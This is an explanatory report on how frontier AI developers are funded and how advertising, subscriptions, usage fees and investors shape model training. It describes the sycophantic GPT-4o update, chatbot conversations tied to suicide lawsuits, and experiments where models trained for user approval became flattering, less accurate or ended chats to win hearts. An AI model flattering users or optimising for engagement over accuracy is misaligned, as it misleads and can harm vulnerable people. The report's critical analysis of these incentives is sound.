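# How Frontier AI Developers Are Funded and How Each Source of Money Shapes Their Incentives

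## What frontier AI costs and who pays for it

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. They all offer similar models that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer, but their money comes from different sources. Some comes from subscribers and from businesses that pay according to how much they use. Advertisers pay OpenAI directly, and at Google and Meta advertising revenue supports the whole company. Investors provide very large sums in the hope of making a profit. A few smaller developers rely on donations or public money instead.

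### Training and inference

Frontier developers spend most of their money on computing, both to build models and to run them whenever someone uses them.

Developers make a model by training it. A model consists of a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the model reads text in small pieces and predicts each next piece. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the parameters to make the correct predictions slightly more likely. This process covers trillions of pieces of text and runs on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In later rounds, the developer rewards the model for good answers and for finishing tasks. The developer also pays for experiments that lead nowhere, and usually starts work on the next model long before it has recouped the cost of the current one. It pays for training before the model has any customers, and that cost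 is the same whether ten people or a billion use the model.

Inference means running the finished model to produce answers, and its computing cost grows with use. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model's parameters. Before it starts, the model has to process whatever is already in the conversation. Many current models also write long stretches of reasoning that the user never sees, which adds to the cost. So longer answers cost more, and the same question costs more to answer late in a long conversation than at the start of a new one.

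A search engine's free users cost less to serve because it does most of the heavy work ahead of time, by crawling the web and building an index. When someone types a query, it finds and ranks matches from the index, and it can show the same results to others who type the same words. An assistant can reuse much less because it writes each reply for a particular conversation. Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how large the gap is, because developers rarely publish the cost of an answer. Search engines have also taken on part of the same expense by putting model-written summaries above their links.

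Prices give a rough idea of what it costs to serve a user. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, reports that Anthropic charges businesses $2 for every million tokens that its model Sonnet 5.5 reads and $10 for every million that it writes. A 500-word answer is about 700 tokens, which comes to 0.7 of a cent, so ten of those a day would come to about $2 a month. Asking the model to read a 100-page document would add perhaps 13 cents each time. Anthropic's own cost is presumably lower than these prices, but users on free plans pay none of it. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026 by Sacra's count, and at that scale even a couple of dollars a month per user would add up to an enormous sum.

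The cost of serving each user can also rise as agents become a larger part of the business. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps with little supervision, and each step runs the model again. An agent fixing a bug may read dozens of files, run tests and check its own changes. Developers try to limit these costs by making models more efficient, storing the processed form of recurring text, and keeping their chips busier.

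Anthropic's costs are now public because it had to file a prospectus for its initial public offering in November 2026. It filed the first version on 26 October and added unaudited third-quarter accounts on 2 November. Sacra puts the quarter's spending on compute (computing capacity) and infrastructure at $9.9 billion, more than half of the $17.5 billion in total operating expenses that Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Sacra cautions that the $9.9 billion covers more than serving customers, so it does not show how much Anthropic makes or loses on an answer.

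Anthropic bought about $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, for which it pays significantly more than under its multi-year contracts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It has also committed to spending far more over the longer term. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, with at least $121.3 billion going to Google's cloud business. About half of the total falls due before 2031 and almost all of the rest by 2045, according to Sacra, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $67.8 billion of revenue over a year. Its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, though most of them pay as they go and the company has been growing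 very fast.

### Revenue, capital and the annualised run rate

Revenue is what customers pay for a product and what advertisers pay to reach its users. Capital is money from investors, who expect a return and receive a share of the company or a claim to repayment. A donation is money from a donor who wants no financial return.

A developer needs capital because it has to train a model and reserve chips before customers can pay to use the model. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus. Sacra puts the amount raised lower, at about $125 billion. Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record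 IPO* (2026).

A company receives money only from the shares it sells itself. The latest version of Anthropic's prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 17 November and covered 825 million shares. Anthropic was selling 801 million of them, and existing shareholders were selling the other 24 million and keeping the proceeds. Once the shares trade on the stock exchange, buyers pay other investors rather than the company.

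The way a developer raises capital can also make it hard to tell whether it is losing money. For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion. The operating loss is the costs of running the business minus revenue, and it includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Nearly all the rest of the net loss comes from Anthropic's arrangements with investors. It had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it owes the lenders are worth more, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though the company pays out no cash. Over the first nine months of the year, the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, by Sacra's figures, while its accounts showed a net loss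 of $104 billion.

Most revenue figures quoted for AI companies are annualised run rates. A run rate scales a recent month's or quarter's revenue up to a year, so $1 billion in a month becomes $12 billion. If a company is growing quickly, its run rate can be far above what it has earned in any year. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Sacra, but its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion. Both figures are right, because Anthropic earned much more in December than in January. Sacra estimates a run rate of $80 billion for the end of October 2026, while Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year.

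Comparing two companies' run rates also takes care. In August 2026 Anthropic's had reportedly passed $65 billion, while OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told staff that OpenAI's had reached $40 billion. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) warns that the two companies may not measure revenue the same way. For instance, a developer that sells through another company's cloud service might count everything the customer pays or only the share it keeps.

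### The sources of money

The table lists who pays, or might pay, for frontier AI. Some payers have more than one role. A government is an ordinary customer when one of its agencies buys access to a model, but a funder when it pays for a model to be developed. Google has invested in Anthropic, supplies it with computing capacity and sells Claude to its own cloud customers.

| Source | Who pays | What the payment depends on | A developer that relies on it |
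|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Companies that want to reach an assistant's users | How many people see the ads, click on them or go on to buy | OpenAI, for a small part of its revenue |
| Fixed subscriptions | Individuals, and employers who buy seats for staff | Whether the subscriber renews; within the plan's limits, heavy and light users pay the same | OpenAI, through ChatGPT's paid plans |
| Payment by use | Businesses, software developers, public agencies | The amount of model use, usually in tokens | Anthropic |
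| Investors | Shareholders and lenders | The return they expect from later profits or a higher share price | Anthropic |
| Donations and endowments | Philanthropists and foundations | The donor's view of the work; for an endowment, the returns on the invested fund | Allen Institute for AI |
| The state | Taxpayers, through governments and public research bodies | Budgets, policy goals and the terms of a grant | The Swiss universities behind Apertus |

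The Allen Institute for AI is a non-profit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Apertus is an open model that two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. Neither the institute nor the Apertus project trains models at the frontier. They are in the table because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all run mainly on commercial revenue and investors' money, so the nearest examples of other kinds of funding are smaller developers.

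### What the main developers earn now

According to Sacra's reading of Anthropic's amended prospectus, customers who pay by use brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21%. None of the revenue came from advertising. Subscriptions range from $20 a month for an individual to $200 for someone who wants a much larger allowance. The two categories overlap a little, since a large company may pay a monthly fee for each employee's seat and then pay separately for tokens.

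More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and together they accounted for 74% of revenue in that period. About 40 million smaller customers made up the rest. The five largest customers contributed roughly a quarter of revenue between January and September, although none passed 10%.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, expected one sometime in 2027. Until then, what outsiders know about the company's finances depends on leaks and on what executives tell investors. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's own projections.

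Advertising is a small part of that. OpenAI shows ads to people on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, a paid tier, and in October it reported having 100,000 advertisers. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the ad business at a $2 billion annualized run rate before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). Advertising is therefore about 4% of OpenAI's $50 billion total revenue, or 6% at the seasonal peak. The lower figure is probably the better guide for now, because the higher one projects sales from the busiest shopping days of the year across a full year.

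The other 94 to 96% is harder to divide. Friar told investors in August that OpenAI now made more from business customers than from consumers, a change for a company that grew through ChatGPT subscriptions, but OpenAI has not published an exact split. That split would not be comparable with Anthropic's, because Friar divided revenue by type of customer, while Anthropic's prospectus divides it by how customers pay. Businesses, like consumers, can buy fixed monthly seats, so it is unclear how much of OpenAI's revenue rises and falls with use.

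Google, Meta and xAI differ because a larger company pays for their models. Google and Meta use money mostly from their advertising businesses, which are older than the models. SpaceX, which pays for xAI's models, can draw on its rocket launches and satellite internet service, as well as the $75 billion it raised in June. The models' sales do not have to cover their costs, and some of what they earn is not counted as AI revenue, as when Google builds Gemini into its search engine and office software.

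## How a source of money changes what a model is trained to do

Money from advertisers, subscribers and investors affects a model's behaviour only through a series of decisions by people at the company, who can stop its influence at any point.

### From a payment to a model's behaviour

A company that sells ads earns more when people use the product more, and one that sells subscriptions earns more when fewer people cancel. Managers set revenue targets on this basis. When they do, they can weaken the influence of the source of money on the model's training by accepting less revenue or finding a different payer.

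Revenue is a poor guide to whether a change to a model was a good idea, because it arrives late and also depends on prices, marketing and much else. Product teams therefore track a measure that they expect to predict revenue. At OpenAI, that measure is how many people use ChatGPT each day or week. "Adoption drives revenue," the company wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the newspaper that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, and that some colleagues could not see why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure of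 success. A company could instead ask people a month later whether the advice they got was good, but that is slower and more expensive than counting who opened the app.

How often users return matters a great deal when a company chooses which version of a model to release. Developers often train several candidates and compare them in an A/B test, which gives each version to a random group of users and records what they do. If people return more often with one version, the company has a good reason to release it. A company can weaken the influence of return rates by letting another test block the release, such as one that checks whether the model agrees with false statements.

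Developers can also use users' reactions in reinforcement learning, the later rounds of training that reward good answers. Software scores the answers, and if the score includes clicks on a thumbs-up button, the model will produce more of whatever gets a thumbs-up, some of which is flattery. The developer can leave these clicks out, give them little weight or rely on experts' ratings. Even then, the A/B test can push the model in the same direction, because the developer still uses it to choose among candidate versions. A developer can also skip these steps and tell a model to favour a sponsor, as researchers have done in experiments.

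After a model's release, users can complain or leave, reporters can investigate, and courts can award damages. These make bad behaviour expensive for the company, but only once people notice it.

### Why effort moves toward what is measured

Economists studied the underlying problem long before chatbots existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics argued would lead teachers to drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

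Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this with a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure one part of the job, such as whether it finishes on time, but not another, such as care over details or helpful advice. Let t₁ be the builder's attention to the unmeasured part and t₂ the builder's attention to the measured part. The homeowner pays αx + β, where x is the measured result (which improves with t₂), α is the bonus per unit of x, and β is a fixed sum. If t₁ is zero, the job is worthless to the homeowner, however punctual the builder is.

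If α is above zero, only time spent on the measured part earns a bonus, so the builder spends every hour on it and the job is worthless. If α is zero, the builder gains nothing by favouring either part and is willing to split the time as the homeowner asks. The best contract in this model therefore has no bonus, even though the homeowner can measure punctuality well.

The proof assumes that an hour on either part is equally tiring, and that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Someone who works only for the bonus would do nothing for a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a bonus does more good when effort on one task makes the other easier.

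For AI companies, a lot depends on whether encouraging return visits conflicts with giving good advice. Accurate advice presumably brings people back, so a company that rewards return visits will also get some accuracy. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong made roughly this argument to the Times, saying that when users return it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." But flattery also brings people back, and a company can't tell from a count of returning users whether they came back for accuracy or flattery.

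The theory also suggests some remedies. A company can measure the neglected task better, weaken the reward for the measured one, or give the two tasks to different people. An AI company might do the last of these by giving a team that isn't judged on usage the power to stop a release.

### One change under four ways of paying

Suppose a change to a model raises daily return visits by 2% but lowers the accuracy of its advice by 1%, from 900 correct answers in every 1,000 to 891. Four hypothetical companies are considering the change. Each handles 10 million visits a day at a computing cost of 1 cent per visit, so the change would add 200,000 visits and $2,000 in costs a day.

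| Who pays | Extra income a day | Extra cost a day | Immediate effect on the company's finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers, at 2 cents a visit | $4,000 | $2,000 | Gains $2,000 a day |
| 5 million subscribers, at $20 a month | None | $2,000 | Loses $2,000 a day |
| Customers who pay by use, at 3 cents a visit | $6,000 | $2,000 | Gains $4,000 a day |
| A funder, through a fixed grant | None | $2,000 | Loses $2,000 a day |

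Accuracy does not affect any of these figures. It matters to the companies' finances only if people notice the extra mistakes and do something about them.

The company with advertisers gains overall unless the mistakes later reduce its visits by almost 2%. Its advertisers have little reason to object, because they aren't the ones receiving the advice. The company that charges by use gains the most at first, but its customers pay for the answers and so have more reason to check them. Losing customers who account for about 2% of its use would erase the gain.

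The subscription company loses about $60,000 a month, which it would recover if the change kept 3,000 of its 5 million subscribers from cancelling. If people who visit more often also cancel less, this company also has a reason to approve the change. But if bad advice led 3,000 subscribers to cancel, the loss would double.

The grant-funded developer has no financial reason to approve the change, and would save money if people visited less. It might still approve the change if its funder considers the number of users when deciding whether to renew the grant.

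A week-long A/B test would show the extra visits, but the drop in accuracy could go unnoticed unless someone checked the answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented real case is an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and put those with the best intelligence and safety scores into an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users too much. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on 24 April and finishing the next day.

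OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update also added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The other changes involved the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe said he thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

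The new version told people that their ideas were brilliant. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it said the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also caused more serious problems by fuelling anger, reinforcing negative emotions and urging people to act on impulse.

Users complained straight away. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the late-March version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the late-March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding.

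OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The second, dated 2 May, said OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and had released the model because the users who tried it liked it, even though some expert testers had felt it was slightly off. OpenAI said the decision was "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results looked good.

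In its second explanation, OpenAI also says that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but the employees' account makes the release look more like a deliberate choice. Neither explanation mentions that HH brought more people back each day, although the second lists "usage patterns" among what A/B tests measure.

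The case is good evidence for the later steps of the path, from the usage figures through the A/B test to the release. It is weaker evidence for the first step, because nobody has produced a document showing that OpenAI chose HH to raise revenue. OpenAI withdrew its best-performing model within days, so user complaints can override the usage figures when the problem is obvious enough.

### The lawsuits

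By late November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, had sued that August. Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. According to the Times, the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI acknowledged after the suit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

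These conversations began before the April update, so its thumbs-up signal cannot explain them all. The Times found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Cases that reporters find cannot show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway. A more systematic, month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT found that the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes, though this may be because unhappy people use it more. Even so, a company that measures success by time spent will count heavy use by some of its worst-off users as success.

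### Usage targets without advertising

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message, which four employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users 5% by the end of the year.

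Altman followed with a "code red" in December and asked for "better use of user signals" (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, 2025). These signals include the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits. One person who had worked on the model remembered the effect on daily users as "a 'wow' bump". OpenAI still missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

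ChatGPT carried no ads during these events. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that the December memo told staff to put off work on advertising. A company can want people to use its product more because free users may become subscribers, because investors pay for growth or because a rival is catching up. OpenAI was already planning to sell ads, so future advertising revenue may have been one more reason. But the GPT-4o case cannot show that advertising is worse than other sources of money, because ChatGPT was not yet earning money from ads.

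OpenAI has since made some changes that usage targets alone would not explain. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o over the protests of people who had grown attached to it. Only 0.1% of users still chose that model each day, or about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026). In May, OpenAI released a default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, that asks fewer needless follow-up questions in casual conversations. In OpenAI's own tests, the model also made 52.5% fewer false claims than an earlier model on high-stakes topics such as medicine and law (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026).

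### Experiments on training for approval and use

Companies change many things at once, which makes the effect of the reward hard to isolate in their products. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) describes a small experiment with a talking robot in a public place that changed only the reward. Software tried different speaking styles and shifted toward whichever scored best. When the reward was users' ratings, the robot settled on a normal speed, with either short or detailed answers. When the reward was a clean end to the conversation, it settled on short answers at a normal speed. When the reward was a conversation of at least two turns, it favoured slow, short answers and fast, detailed ones, although fast, detailed answers had never led to a clean ending.

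Meta has run a much larger test on users of its Meta AI chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to get more heart emojis from users. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. The team built software to predict which answers would get a heart, then trained three versions of the model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3). Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three.

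Hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight, while hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16% with the higher one. Safety scores fell in both cases. Hearts are rare, so the 28% rise only took them from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages. The helpfulness score comes from software trained on annotators' judgments, so a 16% fall does not mean that 16% more users got bad help. Still, the result closely matches what Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. Hearts and helpfulness generally went together, but putting more weight on hearts left less of the training for helpfulness. Han and colleagues thought some trade-off of this kind was unavoidable with a fixed amount of training.

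The experiment also shows that what earns users' approval can differ from what keeps them engaged. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye more often. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some conversations ended for no reason. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Another Meta team trained chatbots directly for engagement, using ones that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports seven-day A/B tests of eight successive versions. Seven versions raised both how regularly people used the characters, by up to 8.8%, and how much they used them, by up to 19.4%. The other version had learned to score well with the software that estimated users' preferences, but it pleased actual users no more than before. The models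 also got better at following instructions, from 59.2% to 84.8%, so training for engagement improved at least one thing that users would want. Most of the reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because the team found users' clicks too noisy. The tests were too short to tell whether people were glad of the extra time they spent.

A friendlier tone may itself make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to sound warmer had error rates 7.6 percentage points higher, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. A product team that chooses a warmer model because users like it could therefore get a less accurate one, even if no one rewarded false answers.

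*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training and found that most of their sycophancy was present once they had learned from example answers, before they were trained on preferences. Even before they had learned to follow instructions, the models sided with the user's stated opinion about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Across three kinds of sycophancy test, training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, although *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of training on approval.

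These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, whose proportions may differ. Developers could still be responsible for the sycophancy, because they choose the example answers, and Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit when sycophancy increases use. But the result makes a model's flattery weak evidence that its developer was pursuing approval or revenue. Comparing versions of the same model before and after the developer changes the reward, as in Meta's test with hearts, provides better evidence.

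## How advertising in AI assistants works and what it rewards

ChatGPT had no ads when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it has shown them since 9 February 2026. These are separated ads, which are labelled, appear beside or below an answer, and should not influence it. OpenAI says it does not sell sponsored recommendations, in which a payment to the developer influences what the answer recommends.

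### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can show ads to people on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. It can also show them to people who aren't logged in. The Plus, Pro, business and school plans have no ads. OpenAI also doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18, or to those its software classifies as under 18 based on signs such as the topics they discuss and when they log on.

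An ad in ChatGPT normally appears below the answer and shows the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when the image is ready. Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not save to memory, have no ads. OpenAI's policy also bars ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. An ad is not part of the chat model's input unless the user chooses to share it.

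Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. If they reach the lower message limit, they may see a banner with options to buy a subscription or turn ads back on.

### How the system chooses an ad

ChatGPT's ad system selects ads based first on the current conversation, so someone planning meals may see an ad for grocery delivery. If the user allows personalised ads, it can also use past chats, saved memories and ads they have clicked or hidden. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction for the ad space. A shopper may tell ChatGPT their budget, their deadline and what was wrong with their last pair of shoes, far more than most people type into a search engine.

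Advertisers can describe the conversations in which their product would be relevant, but they cannot reserve a particular word or topic.

ChatGPT's own replies are among the signals used to choose ads. An answer that suggests new running shoes may therefore lead to a shoe ad, while one that suggests a week's rest would not. OpenAI can earn more from some answers than from others, even if advertisers don't influence the answers.

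*Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, says that OpenAI runs a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" when several ads are eligible. OpenAI has not published its formula, but auctions of this type usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. Suppose one shop bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the second shop wins with the lower bid. It pays $2.50 a click, the bid that would have matched its rival's score (2.0 divided by 0.8).

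Advertisers can buy in several ways:

- **Per view.** The advertiser sets a maximum price for a thousand showings. The default maximum was $60 when PPC Land reported on the launch of bidding by click.
- **Per click.** The advertiser pays only when someone clicks. OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.
- **Per outcome, in part.** The advertiser names a conversion, meaning something it wants the viewer to do, such as buying or signing up, and the most it would bid for one. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* explains that the system uses the predicted chance of a conversion to set the bid. At $40 a sale and a 5% chance that a click leads to one, that would be about $2 a click. The advertiser still pays for clicks or views, so it bears the loss if the prediction is wrong.

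To predict sales, OpenAI has to find out who bought something, and its *Conversion Measurement* describes how it does this. OpenAI adds a code to the ad's link, and OpenAI software on the shop's website, called a pixel, stores the code and reports later purchases. The shop can also send reports from its own servers. If the code is missing, the pixel can collect contact details that a customer types into a form, scramble them into a fixed string and send it to OpenAI for matching. OpenAI may estimate some of the conversions it can't match from patterns in those it can. In August it also began reporting conversions that happen within a day of someone seeing an ad without clicking it, according to PPC Land.

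OpenAI promises users that advertisers never see their chats, and nothing in this system requires advertisers to see them. But OpenAI does learn what people do on the advertisers' websites.

### What an ad earns

For ads that advertisers buy by the click, revenue is a product of four terms:

**revenue = conversations × ads shown per conversation × click rate × price per click**

With 100 million conversations, one ad for every five conversations, a click rate of 1% and a price of $1.72 per click, the developer gets 200,000 clicks and earns $344,000. Doubling the number of conversations, the ads per conversation, the click rate or the price would double the revenue, but each change affects users differently.

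| Term | How the developer can raise it | What it could mean for users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Attract more users, bring them back more often, open new countries | A more useful assistant, or one that encourages needless visits |
| Ads per conversation | Sign up more advertisers, add placements, accept weaker matches | More interruptions |
| Click rate | Match ads better, enlarge them, make them look more like the answer | More relevant ads, or more accidental and misinformed clicks |
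| Price per click | Attract rival bidders, find likelier buyers, change the auction rules | More tracking, and more attention to people about to spend money |

The $1.72 is what one known advertiser paid (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). In data from a panel of users, click rates passed 1% in four countries but not in the United States (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S.*). How often ads appear depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) also found that ads were becoming more common in shopping conversations among Americans using desktop computers.

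At a 1% click rate and $1.72 a click, each ad shown brings in 1.7 cents. A 500-word answer would cost 0.7 cents at Anthropic's price for Sonnet 5.5, so showing an ad below two of every five answers would roughly pay for all five. OpenAI's inference costs could be quite different, and the $1.72 comes from a single advertiser, which is a weak basis for an average.

The price may also be hard to sustain. A visit from a ChatGPT ad brought shops 89 cents in sales, so an advertiser paying the typical $1.72 per visit would lose money even before paying for the goods. Rijo calculates that a click would have to cost about 26 cents to give advertisers the return they get from Google. At that price, an ad with a 1% click rate would earn about a quarter of a cent, less than the 0.7 of a cent for a single answer. *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* (Southern, 2026) also reports that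 most advertisers saw no sales from their ChatGPT ad visits.

Sales per visit can understate an ad's value, because some people buy later or in a shop. OpenAI cites an online retailer whose sales were three times its ad spending over 28 days, but OpenAI chose the example, so it may not be typical. OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* for advertisers says there are no performance benchmarks yet. *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* (Osmundson, 2026) advises advertisers to judge the ads by sales and serious enquiries, since cheap clicks can mislead. If many follow that advice, OpenAI will have to show that its ads lead to sales.

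### From the February test to December

In 2024, Sam Altman called ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort for us as a business model" (Localogy, *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI put off its advertising work during its "code red" in December 2025. On 16 January 2026, it announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT (Goldman, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, Fortune, 2026).

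The test began with logged-in adults in the United States. The Keyword reported that several advertisers could not spend their budgets because so few ads appeared, and that OpenAI had begun showing ads to people who were not logged in. OpenAI next added Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had also added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. At the end of that month it put the total at more than 40 countries.

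Buying an ad also became easier. OpenAI first sold ads through its own staff and agencies, then in May opened a website where American businesses could buy them directly. It added bidding for conversions in July, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Geo Exclusions, and Bulk API*. By late August, most campaigns used bids per click or per outcome, and small and medium-sized companies accounted for what OpenAI called "a material share" of the ad business.

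OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, put the annualised run rate of the company's ad business at $1 billion. The rate had been $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. It reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday.

Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's goal was $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The latest run rate is above $2.5 billion, but ad revenue for the year will almost certainly be well below that. If the run rate rose steadily between the reported figures and stayed at $3 billion through December, OpenAI would earn about $0.9 billion from ads in 2026, a little over a third of its goal.

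Even so, this is fast growth. Google launched its self-service ad system in October 2000 and first earned more than $1 billion in a year in 2003. But OpenAI had an easier start, because it already had hundreds of millions of users when it began selling ads and could copy methods that Google had to develop. In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026), who also wrote a history of Google's rise, thinks the resemblance holds only "if you squint".

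### Anthropic's case against ads

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads, and mocked ads in chatbots in a Super Bowl commercial. In *Claude is a space to think*, it argues that ads reward a company for how long people spend with an assistant and how often they return, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. Ads also give the assistant a reason to look for a sale. Anthropic's example is a user who sleeps badly and needs help finding the cause, which may have nothing to do with anything they could buy. Anthropic also argues that advertising tends to spread once a company has built it into its revenue targets.

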